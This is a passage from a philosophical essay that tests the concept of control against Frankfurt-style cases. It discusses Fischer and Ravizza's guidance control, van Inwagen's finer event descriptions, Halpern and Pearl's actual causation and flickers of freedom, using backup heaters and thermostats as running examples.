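Frankfurt's conclusion is about responsibility, and a heater isn't responsible for anything. One could also agree that Jones is responsible but say that he lacked control. Fischer (1982) took this position in *Responsibility and Control*, writing of a person in Jones's situation that "you can be in charge without being in control". Fischer used "control" to mean the freedom to do otherwise.

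Fischer also distinguished two ways in which a person can be unable to do otherwise. Something may actually compel her, or nothing may compel her but something would stop her if she started to do anything else. ΔP does not distinguish these cases. It is zero for the dummy thermostat because a central plant heats the room, and it is also zero for the main heater because a backup would have heated the room if the main heater had not.

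In their later work, Fischer and Ravizza used the word "control" for both being in charge and having alternatives. *Regulative control* requires alternatives, while *guidance control* depends on what actually produces the behaviour and so does not require them. Sally has guidance control of the car when she steers it to the right, but she lacks regulative control over whether it goes right.

Guidance control requires a person's behaviour to come from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the mechanism that actually operated, such as Sally's ordinary deliberation, and change the reasons. If a child had run into the road on the right, Sally would have tried to steer left. The instructor would have stopped her, but only by replacing her steering with his own, so his intervention does not count against her having guidance control.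 In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, but it need only act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one case.

Guidance control therefore doesn't do without alternatives altogether. The person has none, but the mechanism does, when we consider it apart from the backup.

This suggests a version for heaters, with temperatures in place of reasons. On a colder night the main heater would have run longer, and on a milder one it would have shut off. A heater jammed at full power would also have kept the room above 19 degrees, but it would not have responded to the weather. So only the main heater has something like guidance control, although ΔP is zero for both.

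Other philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defend the need for alternatives by appealing to general abilities. Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness without a car, can still drive in the sense that he has the skill. Jones likewise keeps his general ability to choose something else, because Black only monitors him. The main heater has a general ability to leave rooms cold, which it could exercise in any room without a backup. But a heater in a cupboard has this ability too, so an account of control that uses it must also require that the heater actually warmed the room.

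Omissions are also a problem for guidance control. In an example that Carl Ginet gave Fischer, a man believes he could stop the rain at any time by saying a prayer, and he chooses not to. His inability to stop the rain is no part of why he didn't stop it, so Frankfurt's reasoning seems to make him responsible for failing to do so, which is absurd. In a similar case, Bob sees a robbery and decides not to bother phoning the police, unaware that every phone in the city is dead. He may be to blame for not trying to call them, but not for failing to call them.

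Fischer once explained this difference by saying that someone who does nothing has nothing to guide, so regulative control is the only kind available. He and Ravizza later gave up the claim that responsibility differs in this way between actions and omissions. One problem for the claim is the case of a lazy lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer. If he had even considered a rescue, a hidden phobia would have paralysed him. He seems responsible for not attempting a rescue, though he could not have attempted one.

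The lifeguard had no control over whether the swimmer survived, whatever else we blame him for. Fischer's original explanation therefore still looks right about control. A thermostat can keep a room from overheating by leaving the boiler off only if it could have turned the boiler on. A dummy thermostat also leaves the boiler off, but it could not have turned it on. The openness condition is therefore hard to give up for controllers that bring about a result by not intervening, even if guidance control is enough for those that intervene.

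### Describing the outcome more finely

Someone who wants to keep the openness condition for every case could say that we described the outcome too loosely. It was not guaranteed that the room would be warm *because of the main heater*, since that would not have happened if the main heater had failed.

Fischer uses a vote to set out van Inwagen's argument. Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Reagan if he shows an inclination to vote for Carter, but Jones votes for Reagan on his own. Van Inwagen holds that events with different causes are different events. The vote Jones cast is therefore not the vote the device would have produced, and he could have prevented the one he cast. He could not have prevented the general fact that he votes for Reagan, but van Inwagen holds that he isn't responsible for that fact.

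Fischer has two objections. First, slightly different causes don't always seem to produce a different event. If the Emperor of Japan had started the attack on Pearl Harbor with "Destroy Pearl Harbor now" instead of "Commence the attack", it would be odd to call it a different attack. Second, Jones cannot deliberately bring about the alternative, because if he leaned towards Carter, the device would take over and his own reasoning would no longer matter. So the possibility of a different event does not show that Jones was able to do something different.

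The objection about deliberate action is weaker for a heater, which never deliberates. The outcome "the main heater keeps the room warm" meets both conditions, and sometimes we care about that outcome. If the backup runs on expensive electricity, the landlord will want to know which heater ran, though the tenant probably won't.

John Locke's example of a contented prisoner shows that a more precise description can also remove a puzzle. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes, finds someone there he has longed to see, and gladly stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes his staying, which he could not avoid, from his decision to stay. He could have decided to try the door, so we can hold him responsible for the decision but not for the staying. This distinction doesn't help with Jones, because Black would, if necessary, have brought about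 Jones's decision as well as his action.

Finer descriptions cause a problem because they can make any outcome open. The tenant of the dummy room cannot affect its temperature, but she can affect whether the room is at 20 degrees while the dial points to 20. That outcome is open for her, and if the dial starts at 12 and she turns it to 20, she brings it about, even though she has controlled only the dial.

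We also can't infer control of the original outcome from control of the finer one. The main heater determines whether it warms the room, and by running, it also determines that the backup does not. But it does not determine whether one of the two warms the room, since the backup would do so if the main heater didn't.

Combining outcomes can create control as well as remove it. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza consider a principle that anyone who is not responsible for A is also not responsible for "A or P", for any P. The matching principle for control is false. On a dry day, a tenant has no control over whether it rains, but she can control whether "it is raining or the heating is on" by switching on the heating. We therefore have to test each outcome separately, and the finer description doesn't answer the original question about the warm room.

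### Holding the backup fixed

Another reply keeps the outcome as it was and changes the comparison. Let m be 1 if the main heater runs and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for the backup. The room is warm if either of them is 1, and the backup runs exactly when the main heater does not:

b = 1 − m.

On the actual night, m = 1 and b = 0. If we set m to 0 and let the backup respond, b becomes 1 and the room is warm. If we set m to 0 but hold b at its actual value of 0, the room is cold, so the outcome depends on the main heater when the backup is held fixed.

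Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made this kind of comparison the basis of an account of *actual causation*, which concerns what caused a particular event on a particular occasion. In the version Halpern published in 2015, one event is an actual cause of another if

1. both events occurred;
2. there is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the first event, the second no longer occurs;
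3. the first event includes nothing superfluous.

By this test, the main heater caused the room to be warm. Betty caused the destruction of the camp, because the camp would have survived if there had been no explosion and the rest of the glacier had still stayed where it was. You also caused the dog's death, because the train would have stopped safely if you had left the switch alone and Peter had still not touched it.

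The reply also suggests a better experiment. To find out what the main heater contributes, a technician should lock the backup off before comparing nights with the main heater on and off. On freezing nights, ΔP would then be 1 instead of 0. The dummy thermostat's ΔP would still be 0, whatever else we held fixed.

But we need a rule about what we may hold fixed. Suppose a valve sends hot water to a radiator through either a left pipe or a right pipe. A plumber turns it to the right, and the room is warm. If we hold the left pipe empty, as it actually was, and imagine that he had not turned the valve, no water reaches the radiator and the room is cold. By the test, his choice of pipe caused the room to be warm. This adapts an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, in which an engineer switches a train between two tracks that later rejoin. Most people would deny that choosing the track made the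 train arrive.

The same equations can describe both cases, so the equations alone can't tell them apart. Water fills the left pipe exactly when the plumber doesn't turn the valve, just as the backup runs exactly when the main heater doesn't. The room is warm if either pipe carries water, just as it is if either heater runs.

Fischer and Ravizza's book gives one possible rule for deciding whether a consequence depends on what an agent did. They suppose that she did not do it, and they leave out any other event that would have triggered the same consequence but did not actually occur. This excludes a natural avalanche starting and the backup heater turning on, but it's less clear whether it excludes water flowing through the left pipe.

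It may help to require that the imagined combination could really occur. Both heaters can fail on the same night, but an undamaged valve always sends the water one way or the other. This explains imperfectly why we treat the two cases differently, since pipes sometimes get blocked. If the left pipe were blocked half the time, we would start to give the plumber some credit for choosing the right-hand one. So anyone applying the rule has to judge which failures are worth considering.

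Holding the backup fixed also fails if both heaters run all night and either would have been enough. With one heater held on, switching off the other makes no difference. The Stoics had a similar example, in which a dog chained to a cart runs happily behind it. If the dog had stopped running, the cart would have dragged it along, and if the chain had broken, the dog would have kept running.

### Flickers of freedom

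Some defenders of the principle of alternate possibilities deny that Jones lacks alternatives. Margery Naylor pointed out that Jones could have avoided acting *on his own*, because if he had leaned the other way, Black would have intervened. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom". He thinks they are not robust enough to explain why Jones is responsible, because if Black intervened, something would happen to Jones without his doing anything. Defenders reply that the alternative may matter only as a sign that nothing determined Jones's action, or that not choosing on his own is a way of doing otherwise.

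The two-heater room has flickers too. If the room loses 2 degrees an hour without heating and the backup takes three minutes to start, the temperature falls by a tenth of a degree before the backup starts. For a main heater that holds the room at 20 degrees, this makes the outcome "the room never falls below 19.95 degrees" open, but not "the room stays above 19 degrees", because the room only falls to 19.9.

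An alternative may also have nothing to do with the outcome. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurt steals John's lunch when Kurt could instead have sat down and whistled a tune. If whistling would never have occurred to him, that option hardly explains why he is to blame. McKenna therefore proposed a stricter principle, which required the alternative to be in the person's control, less bad than what she did, and something she could reasonably have considered. He then argued that even this principle fails in a case like Frankfurt's.

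A different objection is about timing. Black has to act before Jones decides, so he needs some earlier sign of what Jones will do. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always have twitched when he was about to choose one option and never when he was about to choose the other. Either the sign determines the decision or it doesn't:

- If it does, something earlier has settled what Jones will do. People who think determinism rules out responsibility will then deny that he is responsible.
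- If it doesn't, Jones may still decide the other way after giving the sign that keeps Black idle. He then has a real alternative.

Defenders of Frankfurt have tried to design cases that avoid both results. In one by Derk Pereboom, Joe is considering whether to claim an illegal tax deduction. He can decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurs to him, and nothing determines whether it will. A neuroscientist's device would detect such a reason and make Joe cheat. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats without the device intervening. Alfred Mele and David Robb imagine a process in Jones's brain that will produce a certain decision at a set time unless he makes it himself at that moment, so nobody has to predict what he will decide. Critics reply that if such a process closes off every other decision, it is hard to distinguish from something that determines what Jones decides.

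Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, rejects all these cases for a more basic reason. They require a mechanism that could cause a person to perform an action she cannot avoid, which Alvarez argues is inconsistent with what it is to act. In 2020 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reported that little consensus had emerged from the debate.

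Neither the dilemma nor Alvarez's argument can be used to defend the openness condition in the case of the heaters. A backup heater doesn't have to predict anything, because it can start after the main heater has failed, while the walls and furniture keep the room warm. It also doesn't have to make the main heater do anything. In "Erosion", the glacier's breakup wouldn't have depended on any information about Betty's plans. Difficulties about how Black could guarantee a *decision* therefore don't apply to outcomes in the outside world, which the definition of control is mainly about.

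Another defence is that the examples are too strange to tell us much about ordinary responsibility. That may well be true of brain implants, but an account of control should be able to deal with ordinary examples, such as dual-control cars at driving schools and emergency generators in hospitals.

### The two heaters together

We can also accept that the main heater did not control whether the room stayed warm, and say that the two heaters together did. The pair is then one controller with four options: both heaters on, only the main heater on, only the backup on, or both off. The room would be cold with both off, so the outcome is open for the pair. The pair's actual action, running the main heater with the backup idle, kept the room warm. The pair therefore meets both conditions, and would also have met them if both heaters had run all night.

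This reply explains why people install backups. A landlord who adds a backup heater reduces the main heater's ΔP, but the two heaters together are more likely to keep the room warm. If each heater fails on one night in 20, independently of the other, both fail on one night in 400.

Voting often works in the same way. When Ann, Ben and Cara all vote for a motion, no single vote is decisive, because the motion would still have passed two to one if any one of them had voted against it. But it would be strange to conclude that nobody controlled the result, since any two of them together could have defeated the motion.

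The group must not contain idle members. If we add the dummy thermostat to the two heaters, the group of three still meets both conditions, although the dummy contributes nothing. We should therefore look for the smallest group that meets them, removing any member it doesn't need. This removes the dummy but keeps the backup heater. If we dropped the backup, it would become part of the surroundings again, and the outcome would happen whatever the remaining heater did.

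Saying that the pair had control does not identify which heater warmed the room. Both heaters belong to the pair, but only the main one used fuel while the backup sat idle. To distinguish them, we still have to look at what actually happened, either by holding the backup fixed or by asking which heater had guidance control. Similarly, Sally and her instructor together controlled whether the car went right, but Sally was the one steering.

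"Erosion" is harder because the melting glacier can't share control with Betty. On the account of action that includes thermostats and excludes candle flames, the glacier doesn't act, because no part of it selects one of several outputs. Without a joint controller, nobody controlled whether the camp would survive that day. Betty still destroyed the camp, and if she chose the moment of the explosion, she may have controlled exactly when it was destroyed.
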